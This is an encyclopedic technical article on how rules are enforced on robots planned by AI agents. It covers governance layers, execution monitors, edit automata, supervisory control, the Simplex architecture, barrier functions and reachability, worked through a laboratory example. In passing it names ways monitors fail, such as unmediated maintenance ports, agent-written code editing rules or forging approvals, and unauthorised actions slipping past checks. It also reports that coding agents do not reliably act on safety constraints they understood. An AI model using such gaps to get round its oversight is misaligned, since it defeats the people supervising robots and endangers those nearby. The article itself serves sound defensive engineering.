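# Enforcing rules on robots run by AI agents: constrained planning, execution monitors and irreversible physical effects

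## What it means to put a robot under rules

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives a physical setting and chooses actions that a machine carries out there. The machine can be a robot arm, a car, a delivery cart or a humanoid. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a write-up of a panel at the SAE World Congress for vehicle engineers, describes embodied AI for non-specialists as "AI that can do something physical". When such a system makes a mistake, the result may be a collision or a spilled chemical. The people responsible for it therefore want to settle parts of its behaviour in advance, such as where it may go, how fast it may move and what it has to ask about first. Enforcing a rule means arranging the software and hardware so that the robot follows it even when the agent would have chosen otherwise.

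A machine that only predicts its next arm movement is a weak example of an agent. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "agentic robots" for systems that plan and coordinate a whole task and revise the plan from feedback. A robot sent to fetch something from a drawer has to choose how to open it, check that it opened, and then either reach in or pull again. General-purpose models can now do some of this without special training. In a comparison the survey cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed more than three-quarters of its attempts at 42 simulated manipulation tasks, but its average success rate of 22.48% was still higher than the 19.34% of the best purpose-trained robot model.

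Early industrial robots needed few such rules because fences kept people away from them. General Motors put the first, Unimate, on a production line in 1961, where it repeated a fixed program. Opening a barrier cut the robot's power, but in 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant, jumped over one and died when the robot pinned him. Later "collaborative" robots work without a fence and slow or stop when a sensor detects a person, as Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics* describes. Today's industrial standard allows a protected robot cell to rely on scanners or light curtains, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Planners built on language models came next. SayCan (2022) matched spoken requests to skills the robot could perform, and AutoRT (2024) screened proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution".

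The word "policy" has two meanings in this field. In robot learning, a policy is the function, often a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for such low-level controllers. In security and administration, a policy is a stated rule, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way. From here on, "policy" means a stated rule about what a robot may, must or must not do, and the learned function is always a "control policy". The distinction matters because a control policy may well have learned to move gently around people, but nobody can inspect it and read a speed limit.

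### A bottle of solvent

Someone in a shared chemistry laboratory might ask a wheeled robot with one arm to fetch a glass bottle of solvent. The robot works under four rules: it must stay out of a storeroom unless authorised, slow down near people, never mix certain chemicals, and ask before discarding anything.

Laboratories already run machines much like it. *Autonomous Manipulation of Hazardous Chemicals and Delicate Objects in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a wheeled base with a single arm that picks up and places chemical containers. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works with "mobile robotic chemists", one of which has run for eight days straight. According to the paper, these robots generally operate as if the job is going to plan. The laser scanner on the base keeps the robot from driving into things, but it does not detect a dropped vial, a contaminated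 glove or a puddle on the floor. A robot can drop a sample and carry on without any signal that something went wrong.

### From a sentence to the motors

The request for solvent passes through several layers of software before the robot moves. The top layer is a planner, usually a language model that also takes in images. It turns the request into steps: drive to the shelf, find the bottle, grasp it, and carry it back. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current example. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a "high-level brain" that hands physical execution to something else, and shows it directing a four-legged Spot robot to fetch a snack.

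The next layer down holds skills, which are routines for one bounded job each, such as grasping a bottle. Engineers may write a skill by hand or train it. One kind of trained skill is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents one that controls a full humanoid. A hand-written skill normally has a motion planner and controller below it. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a standard software library works out which joint angles put the hand in the right place, finds a path without collisions and keeps every joint inside its range. The motors and brakes are the lowest layer.

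The main reason for this layering is that a language model cannot always answer within the deadlines of real-time control. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that putting one directly in the control loop risks delays and oscillating movement. Lower layers therefore handle the fast reactions. The platform in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), for example, can detect a stalled motor or lower the arm step by step without waiting for the model.

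A rule can apply at any of four points on the way down.

A rule can apply to the task before any planning, by checking whether the person asking has the authority to order something from the storeroom. Once there is a plan, a check can reject it if its steps go through a forbidden door. Software can also inspect each command as it goes out. Wang and colleagues do this for every movement of the robot's base. Their software takes a fresh reading of the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, blocks navigation if no direction is clear, and shortens a straight move to the free distance. The coding-agent platform similarly caps speed and gripper force on every request, including requests from code the model has just written, and starts with motion locked. Hardware can also enforce rules, through an emergency stop, a gripper too weak to crush glass, or a lock on the storeroom. The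 lock works whatever the software does, but it also keeps out a robot that has permission.

Rules need to be enforced at more than one level. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) assigns forbidden goals and unsafe sequences to the planner, feasibility to the motion planner, and collisions and stability to the controller. It warns that one level can silently violate a guarantee made at another. The laboratory robot's controller can cap speed on every route, but it cannot rule out a route through the storeroom because it does not distinguish the storeroom from the rest of the floor. *ROSClaw* (2026) describes a layer between a language model and the widely used robot software ROS 2. The layer validates, blocks and logs requested actions, but the paper calls the results "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates" and leaves collision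 avoidance to other layers.

*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that a coding agent does not reliably act on a safety constraint it has understood. This is the main reason not to rely on simply telling the model the rules. Wang and colleagues' working convention is to put advice about a single tool in that tool's description, where the model can weigh it. Rules that "the model must never be trusted to follow" go into code that runs on every call and that the model cannot skip.

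### Four kinds of rule

The laboratory's four rules differ in kind, and the difference decides what a check has to have in front of it.

| Kind of rule | In the laboratory | What a check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Stay out of the storeroom unless authorised | Who gave the order, what they may authorise, where the robot is |
| Order in time | Ask first, discard afterwards | A record of what has already happened |
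| Physical limit | Slow down near people | Positions and speeds, measured many times a second |
| Effect on the world | Never mix certain chemicals | What is in each vessel, and what pouring would do |

Checking a permission is close to a lookup, provided the robot's map is right. Rules about order require a record of earlier events. Dropping a vial in the bin is the same motion whether or not somebody approved it a minute ago, so a check that examines only the present moment cannot tell an approved drop from an unapproved one. Physical limits are easy to write as numbers but hard to meet on time, because a heavy base takes a while to slow down.

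Rules about effects are awkward to enforce because the robot's motion doesn't show whether an action is dangerous. In a laboratory example from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker is routine unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The instruction itself looks harmless, and the information that reveals the danger is in the laboratory's sample-tracking records. A speed cap, a force limit and a list of forbidden rooms would all allow the pour. To prevent it, someone has to connect the rule to the records, and the records have to be correct.

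Sensors can cover part of the gap, but they usually detect a hazard only after it has occurred. The robot of Veeramani and colleagues films the floor ahead and samples the air for chemical vapour. If either signal suggests a hazard, the robot stops and a second model classifies the object on camera. The robot drives on if the object is harmless; otherwise it messages a chemist with a picture and waits for permission to continue. This is a sensible way to deal with a spill that has already happened, but a rule against mixing chemicals has to take effect before they are poured.

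The kinds of rule also overlap. "Ask before discarding" is a rule about order, but its purpose is to prevent an effect, the loss of a sample. The storeroom rule becomes a physical limit once the robot is rolling towards the open door, because the robot needs some distance to stop.

### Policy-constrained execution

Qin and colleagues define putting a robot under rules as "policy-constrained execution". Every action the agent initiates must be evaluated against an explicit set of rules before it goes ahead, and must stay open to observation, interruption and intervention while it runs. They contrast this with two weaker arrangements. In unconstrained execution, the agent calls on the robot's abilities directly. In "static prevalidated" execution, the system checks and approves an action once and does not monitor it afterward.

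Their design separates three roles. The agent proposes. A "capability package" is a skill with a label attached, stating among other things its preconditions, the permissions it requires, how risky it is, whether its effects have a way back, and in which settings it may run. The governance layer, software outside the agent, decides what actually happens. They write this as

*E* = GOV(*P*, *C*, Π, Γ, Ω)

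where *E* is the action the robot executes, *P* the agent's proposal, *C* the capability package, Π the rules in force, Γ the context (which room, who has authority) and Ω the live readings from the robot. Take away Ω and evaluate the function once, and what remains is a plan check.

Before an action starts, the governance layer can allow it, deny it, modify it or escalate it to a person. While the action runs, the layer can let it continue, pause it, stop it, roll the robot back to an earlier safe configuration, or hand over control. Modifying an action is especially useful because the agent doesn't have to plan again. The rules also depend on the setting, so the layer may allow a grasp unchanged in simulation but reduce its force in a room with people.

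Qin and colleagues describe an errand much like the one with the solvent. The agent proposes to navigate, locate the object, grasp it and carry it. The governance layer approves the first two steps unchanged, but approves the grasp at lower force and speed because people share the workspace. When someone walks into the zone around the robot, the execution monitor, the component that watches the running system, detects this. The robot pauses, a human supervisor decides how to proceed, and work resumes once the area is clear. A single check at the start would have correctly approved the same plan, but it could not have detected the person who arrived later. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, methods that only check beforehand caught none of the violations that arose during execution, and the monitor caught only 61%.

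They also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks. The proof assumes that there is exactly one channel to the robot, that it runs through the governance layer, and that the rules cover every registered capability without contradicting each other. A maintenance port that accepts motor commands would break the guarantee. Consistent rules are also a lot to assume in a laboratory where the safety officer and three research groups all write them.

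The definition also doesn't specify what intervention can still achieve. Software agents usually work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that contains their mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that no sandbox contains a physical action and that many such actions cannot be undone, so they conclude that enforcement has to come before the action. Once a robot has dropped a bottle of solvent, stopping the arm does not mend the bottle, and rollback returns the robot to an earlier position but leaves the solvent on the floor. For such effects, enforcement depends almost entirely on the check before the action, when the least is known about how the action will turn out.

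### What would count as evidence

Five kinds of evidence can help show whether such rules hold. A mathematical guarantee can establish that a rule cannot fail, as long as its assumptions about sensors, brakes and disturbances are true of the actual machine. Simulated tests can count how often agents break rules when nothing stops them, over thousands of attempts that would be too dangerous with real materials such as acid. Experiments on physical robots can show whether a method still works with slow sensors and slipping grippers, but they usually cover only a few rooms and a few dozen tasks. Records from deployed fleets can give failure rates in ordinary use, but only for the events that operators record. Accident investigations can explain how several protections failed together in a particular case. Legal requirements and technical standards specify what a builder has to show before a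 robot goes to work and who is responsible if it causes harm.

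## Theory: what an execution monitor can and cannot enforce

The theory of enforceable rules began in computer security, where the aim was to control untrusted programs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program run and terminate it just before a violation. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. Such a mechanism has a record of the steps so far and the step about to happen, but no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

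### What halting can achieve

Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps. A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. The rule must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs. Once the beginning of a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it, because the program might stop at that point and leave the violation standing. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. With P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule", τσ for a finite run τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] for the first *i* steps of σ, the last two conditions read:

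- if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every σ
- if P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some *i*

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, meaning that "nothing bad happens". The term is technical and also covers rules unrelated to physical safety, such as a ban on printing after six o'clock. The storeroom rule is a safety property because an unauthorised entry breaks it at a definite moment, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation.

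A monitor cannot enforce "deliver the solvent eventually". However long the robot has delayed, it may still deliver, so there is never a moment at which the monitor could detect a violation. Rules that require something good to happen eventually are called liveness properties. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Similarly, a robot stopped in the corridor with a flat battery breaks none of the laboratory's four rules.

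Adding a deadline turns delivery into a safety property, because failure is definite once the deadline passes. That alone doesn't make the rule enforceable. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, and points out that time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the rule counts program steps instead, halting works because a halted program takes no more steps. If a robot must switch off a hotplate within five minutes, halting it before it does so guarantees a violation.

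Halting monitors running side by side enforce all their safety properties at once, so a laboratory can use one monitor for doors and another for speed. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it, but it also blocks some harmless runs.

### A monitor for the storeroom door

Schneider builds his monitors as small state machines that run alongside the program. Before each step, the monitor checks for a matching transition. If it finds one, it allows the step and updates its state. Otherwise, it terminates the program. His example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states. The rule "no entry to the storeroom before authorisation" also needs two. In the state "unauthorised", the monitor has no transition for entering the storeroom. An approval moves it to the state "authorised", which has a transition for entering.

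A robot that shut down at every refusal would be of little use, so practical monitors have milder responses, such as the four answers that the governance layer of Qin and colleagues can give before an action starts. Suppose the laboratory adds that the monitor should ask the supervisor when one is on duty and refuse otherwise, and that the robot must wait well back from the door. An errand might then go like this:

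| Event | Answer | What the robot does | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent asks to drive to a shelf in the corridor | Allow | Drives there | Unauthorised |
| The agent asks to drive at full speed to the storeroom threshold | Modify | Drives slowly and stops a metre short | Unauthorised |
| The agent asks to enter; no supervisor is on duty | Deny | Stays where it is | Unauthorised |
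| A supervisor arrives and the agent asks again | Escalate | Waits for the supervisor's answer | Unauthorised |
| The supervisor approves | None needed | Waits | Authorised |
| The agent repeats its request | Allow | Enters | Authorised |

This monitor stores only whether someone has approved an entry, so one approval on Monday opens the storeroom indefinitely. A real monitor would also have to store who gave the approval, for which errand, and when it expires.

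The monitor also needs a definition of "enter". Schneider warns that his file-reading rule holds only if the monitor detects every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A monitor that checks only navigation goals would miss a route through the storeroom to another room, or an arm that reaches in through the doorway while the base stays outside.

### Editing the stream of commands

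A monitor that can refuse one command and let the program continue does more than one that can only halt the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of a stream of actions. It distinguishes four kinds of monitor: those that can only cut the stream off, those that can also suppress single actions, those that can cut the stream off and insert actions but not suppress them, and "edit automata", which can do all three. Denying a command means suppressing it, and modifying one means suppressing it and inserting another.

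Two standards for judging a monitor are soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound.

How much the extra powers add depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if it must pass on each legal action before looking at the next and the program may attempt any action in any order. To enforce any other property, the monitor would have to alter a run that is illegal so far but could still become legal, and it could then no longer reproduce the legal version step for step.

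A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker describe one in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). It withholds actions while making it appear to the program that they have happened, then releases them all when the withheld sequence becomes legal, much as a database commits a transaction. This lets it enforce what they call renewal properties, where an endless run is legal exactly when it has infinitely many legal beginnings. The rule must also permit doing nothing, and a computer must be able to check it on finite runs. One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor withholds all actions until the audit occurs. It cannot make the program perform the audit, but without one the program's other actions have no effect.

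This technique is of little use for robots. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. It also cannot withhold an action that would behave differently later. Most physical actions have both problems. If the monitor pretends that the gripper has closed on the bottle, the next camera image will show an open gripper, and a braking command released two seconds late will have a different effect. Plans are an exception. Because a plan remains text until the robot moves, a plan check can hold back the whole sequence, examine it and then release it, which a monitor working on live commands generally cannot do.

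### Events that no supervisor can prevent

Control engineers studied a similar problem in factories, where some events happen whether or not anyone permits them. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown. The supervisor is control logic that selects, after every event, which controllable events to leave enabled, but it cannot make any of them happen.

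Let *L* be the set of event sequences that are physically possible, *K* the set that the rules permit, *K̄* the set of all beginnings of permitted sequences, and Σᵤ the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the machine to *K* only if

*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

In words, any permitted beginning must still be a permitted beginning after any uncontrollable event that could physically come next. If one breakdown or one push can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one, the supervisor has to step in earlier.

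Ramadge and Wonham show that any set of permitted sequences that fails this test contains a largest subset that passes. Enforcing that subset restricts the machine as little as possible. The subset may be empty, in which case no supervisor can enforce the rule on that machine. For finite models, they give an algorithm that computes the subset, though the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components.

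They illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, though the animals could equally be two autonomous vehicles in a factory. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to get home. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. It lets either animal leave its home room, then confines the other until the first returns, without waiting to see where the first one goes.

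In the storeroom, the equivalent of the door that will not shut is a passing trolley, which can bump a robot waiting on the threshold and push it inside. Because the bump is uncontrollable, the permitted sequences cannot include waiting on the threshold, which is why the monitor in the table stopped the robot a metre short. The size of the gap should depend on how hard a push the laboratory wants to allow for.

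Basin et al. (2012) brought this distinction into Schneider's setting by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Ramadge and Wonham warn that two supervisors that each allow the work to finish can block it when they run together. Halting monitors combine safely, but together they may leave the robot with no permitted action.

### One channel to the motors

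All of these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action, which security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the program cannot alter the monitor or its record of events.

Qin and colleagues prove complete mediation in their Proposition 1, meaning that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks in their governance layer. The first check, an admission gate, determines whether the robot may use the requested skill at all in its current setting. The second, the policy check, examines the particular request. The proof is by contradiction and relies on there being, by design, only one path to the robot, which runs through both checks in order. If the gate had rejected a request, it would never have arrived at the policy check. If the policy check had denied or escalated it, the request would have gone to a log or a person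 instead of the robot.

The argument is short because it depends almost entirely on the assumption of a single path. It is useful in practice because it replaces the vague question of whether the robot checks everything with a concrete inspection. An engineer has to find every route by which a command can reach the motors, including the maintenance port, the handheld controller and any second program able to send velocity commands. Ligatti and colleagues list direct access to a hardware device among the situations in which monitors fail. If the agent writes its own code, the engineer also has to make sure that the code cannot edit the rules and that the agent cannot forge the supervisor's approval.

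Designers must also decide whether the robot should halt or carry on unchecked if the governance layer stops responding. Qin and colleagues have it halt by default, but concede that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical work.

A check can also approve a request it should block. Qin and colleagues audited 240,000 decision logs from their simulations and found no request that had bypassed their checks. Yet in 1,000 trials the checks let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions. Qin and colleagues attribute these errors to violations that depend on context, such as using a registered skill in a setting where the rules do not permit it. Proposition 1 still holds in all 17 cases. The audit is also weak evidence about real machines. The simulated robot had only one channel, so the audit could not have found a forgotten port.

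### A simpler controller in reserve

A monitor that inserts actions needs a sensible action to insert. It cannot keep refusing an aircraft's commands in flight until a better one arrives. The Simplex architecture therefore keeps a second controller ready that is simple enough for engineers to verify. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the more complex one.

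Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed their architecture for factories whose managers were afraid to upgrade their software. One plant they describe never put an improved process into use because the previous code change had stopped production. Majority voting among several copies of the software would not have helped, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect and a fault in an upgraded majority stops the plant. They therefore let a new controller behave differently from the old one, as long as the machine stays out of "mishap" states, which involve damage or injury. Hazardous states lie between the normal operating states and the mishap states, and give the system some room to react.

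Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and it is only allowed to rearrange the items. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

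Robot commands rarely have a correct answer to check against, so Sha's monitor predicts the state that each command from the complex controller would produce. If the simple controller could still keep the machine stable from that state, the command goes ahead, even though nobody has verified the software that produced it. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller is meant to stay within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years.

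For the laboratory robot, the simple controller might do nothing except brake smoothly and hold the bottle upright. A learned control policy could then drive as it liked while enough room remained to stop. (Working out which states are recoverable is a problem in its own right, and the next section takes it up.)

According to Sha, engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault in an agreed list. The list matters for robots because physical damage can change how they move. For example, a damaged wheel changes how a robot responds to its brakes, so a simple controller designed for an intact robot may no longer recover it.

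The guarantee covers only the quantities in the model, usually ones like position and speed, so an arm can remain stable while it pours bleach into acid.

### When the program stops and the machine does not

Schneider saw no obstacle to using his monitors in safety-critical systems, and the theory does carry over as a way of classifying rules. But it assumes that a refused step does not happen. That is true when an operating system refuses to open a file, but a robot already moving at a metre per second keeps rolling after a monitor refuses a drive command. Crossing a threshold changes from a controllable event to an uncontrollable one once the remaining distance is shorter than the braking distance, so the monitor has to deny the command before then to prevent the crossing.

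Checking time usually adds little to the distance a robot travels before a monitor can stop it. Qin and colleagues' two checks together took less than a microsecond in simulation. They estimate that messages in the robot software ROS 2 would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. A robot moving at one metre per second travels half a millimetre in 500 microseconds. Navigation software typically updates only every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so the same robot can travel up to ten centimetres between updates, and it travels further while braking. For control loops that run faster than once a millisecond, Qin and colleagues advise against a separate governance layer and would put the protection in the controller or the hardware.

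The remedy is to replace "do not enter the storeroom" with a stricter rule, such as "do not reach a position and speed from which entry is unavoidable". Any run that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original, and the monitor can enforce the stricter rule while its commands still have an effect. The drawback is that the robot has to slow down early and cannot use the floor right beside the door.

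Some rules need a remedy other than stopping the robot, because stopping is itself dangerous. Schneider's conditions imply that every beginning of a legal run is legal, so a monitor may stop a program at any point without breaking the rule. But a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, and a robot that halts in a fire exit blocks it. In such cases the monitor needs a Simplex-style backup controller to bring the robot to a stable state.

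## Theory: keeping a moving robot inside safe limits

An engineer enforcing the storeroom rule on a rolling robot needs to know which combinations of position and speed make entry unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes such delayed failures, which become unavoidable before they happen, as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The usual remedy is a safety filter, a component between the control policy and the motors that changes commands only as much as needed to keep the robot in safe states.

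### Safe sets

A robot's state is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion. For a wheeled base, these are mainly position, heading and speed. Some states are failures, such as touching a person. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) points out that a state can be unsafe without being a failure, and gives the example of a drone that has not yet hit an obstacle but is flying toward it too fast to avoid it.

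A safe set contains no failures, and the robot can always remain inside it, given its brakes, motors and the assumed disturbances. In symbols, a set Ω qualifies if some control policy π satisfies

*f*(*x*, π(*x*), *d*) ∈ Ω for every state *x* in Ω and every disturbance *d* in the assumed range,

where *f* gives the next state.

Some safe sets are easy to find. If nothing else moves, the set of all states in which the robot stands still, clear of obstacles, is safe. But Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that does nothing, so engineers want a large safe set, ideally the maximal one, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe. A filter based on the maximal set would override only commands that would take the robot out of it. The control policy could then handle only the task, because the filter would prevent its commands from causing a failure. For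 most useful robots nobody can compute the maximal set, so practical filters use a smaller set or an approximation.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set with a single number, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require its rate of change, *ḣ*, to satisfy

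*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. (The general version replaces α*h* with any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero.) The robot may approach the edge, but the permitted rate of approach shrinks with the remaining margin. Even if the robot always uses the full allowance, *h* decays like *e*^(−α*t*) and never reaches zero.

Some earlier methods required *h* never to decrease. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since a robot far from any person could never come closer. Acting only at the edge avoids that restriction, but the commands then change abruptly and the robot may chatter.

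The filter chooses the permitted command *u* nearest to the requested one:

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*_requested‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

For many robots, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this form have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. *h* is a control barrier function only if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available command meets the condition.

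Suppose the laboratory wants the robot to keep 0.5 m from people. Let *h* be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5, and let α be 1 per second. If the person stands still and the robot drives straight at them, *ḣ* is minus the robot's speed, so the speed in metres per second may not exceed the distance in metres minus 0.5. The cap is 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.3 m/s at 0.8 m. If the control policy outputs 0.6 m/s at 0.8 m, the filter reduces it to 0.3 m/s, but it would leave an output of 0.2 m/s unchanged. If the person is walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the cap at 0.8 m becomes −0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away.

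A digital controller applies the condition in steps, so Hsu and colleagues also require the product of α and the length of a control cycle to be less than one. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the laboratory's robot loses at most a tenth of its margin per cycle. Raising α to 20 per second for faster driving would make the product 2, and the robot could cross the edge within one cycle.

### Braking distance and reaction delay

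The barrier function above assumes that the robot can reach any speed instantly. To follow the falling speed cap, the robot must decelerate at α times its speed, which is 1.0 m/s² at 1.0 m/s. A light cart may manage that, but suppose the laboratory's robot is heavy and can brake at only 0.5 m/s².

A robot that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *b* takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers *v*²/(2*b*). From 1.0 m/s, the heavy robot needs 1.0 m to stop. If it starts 1.5 m from the person and brakes instantly, it stops 0.5 m away. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react, it travels another 0.3 m and stops 0.2 m away.

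| Distance to the person | Speed the first version allows | Distance needed to stop from that speed | Gap left | Highest speed that keeps 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.70 m | None: collision at about 0.8 m/s | 1.08 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.86 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.62 m | 0.42 m/s |

The first version allows too much speed at long range and is stricter than necessary close up, because its speed cap grows in proportion to the margin while braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A test in which the robot slowly approaches a person from a metre away would not reveal the long-range problem.

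The repair is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin. With reaction delay τ and distance *D* to the person,

*h* = *D* − 0.5 − *v*τ − *v*²/(2*b*)

The filter now chooses an acceleration instead of a speed. Under full braking, the distance to a stationary person shrinks at rate *v*, but the braking term shrinks just as fast and the delay term shrinks too, so *h* rises. At least one permitted command therefore always exists, namely to brake. (The delay term assumes that the robot holds its speed while it reacts. If it might still be accelerating, the term has to be larger.)

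Ames and colleagues made a similar correction in simulated cruise control. Their first barrier function kept the car 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, but the filter commanded acceleration and braking beyond the comfort limits because nothing bounded the wheel force. They then built barrier functions that account for the distance the car would lose if the lead car braked as hard as it could. With these, the controller braked earlier and kept acceleration and braking within a quarter of gravity. Their lane-keeping barrier contains the same braking term, with sideways speed squared divided by twice the permitted sideways acceleration. The cruise-control derivation assumes no reaction delay, and they leave open how to find such functions for general classes of machine.

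Barrier functions are harder to design by hand for a robot arm than for a car in a lane. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) is a tutorial on building them for complex robots from barrier functions for simpler models. A guarantee for the simpler model may not hold for a heavy robot, however. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) filter the motions of a vision-language-action model by choosing joint velocities. They state that their guarantee extends to the real arm only if its low-level controller follows those velocities closely enough.

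The 0.5 m gap is harder still to guarantee when people move. The heavy robot takes about two seconds to stop from 0.86 m/s, and someone walking at 1 m/s covers two metres in that time. A person can also step within 0.5 m of a parked robot. The laboratory can therefore guarantee the gap only when people approach below some stated speed and the robot has room to retreat.

### Computing the safe set by reachability

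Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set instead of relying on an engineer to guess a good *h*. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and an adversary picks the worst disturbance at every step. With *g*(*x*) for the present margin, negative in a failure state, the calculation works backwards from a final time *H*:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }, with *V*_H(*x*) = *g*(*x*)

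*V* is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both sides play perfectly from state *x*. For the heavy robot, the calculation starts with an unsafe region containing all states closer than 0.5 m. It then repeatedly adds the states from which no command can keep the robot out of that region one time step later, until there are no more to add. The remaining states, where *V* is not negative, form the maximal safe set. For straight-line driving towards a stationary person, with no delay, the edge of this set is the braking curve worked out above.

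The filter passes any command that keeps *V* from going negative under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest command. It restricts the robot as little as possible, but Hsu and colleagues warn that the robot can move erratically near the safety limit when its control policy keeps commanding motion toward that limit. Where *V* is smooth, it can serve as a barrier function, which makes the filter intervene gradually. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods.

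The standard solver divides the state space into a grid, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. The calculation used to take minutes to hours per case, and engineers ran it once, before deployment. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve a three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-variable one 61 times a second on one workstation graphics card. At these speeds, a robot could recompute its safe set when the floor or the load changes. The four-variable grid has only 31 points per side, though, and a solve takes 0.22 seconds with 51. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, and its grid would need nearly 10²¹ cells at 31 points per side.

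Neural networks can approximate *V* without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with up to 80 variables and uses a learned filter to keep a physical model car from colliding. The network learns backwards in time, so errors near the end of the horizon can spread to earlier steps. To limit this, the method corrects the network against simulated runs at each stage. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network to overestimate the unsafe region, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. Both approaches give up some certainty, and Hsu and colleagues caution that a filter relying only on a learned value function comes with no guarantee.

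### Looking ahead at every cycle

A predictive filter checks, at each control cycle, whether the robot could still avoid failure after the requested command, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set. In the basic version, model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the command followed by a fixed fallback such as braking. If the simulated robot comes to rest without a failure, the filter allows the command. Otherwise the robot carries out the fallback, which is available because it passed the check one cycle earlier. The fallback has the same role as the simple controller in the Simplex architecture.

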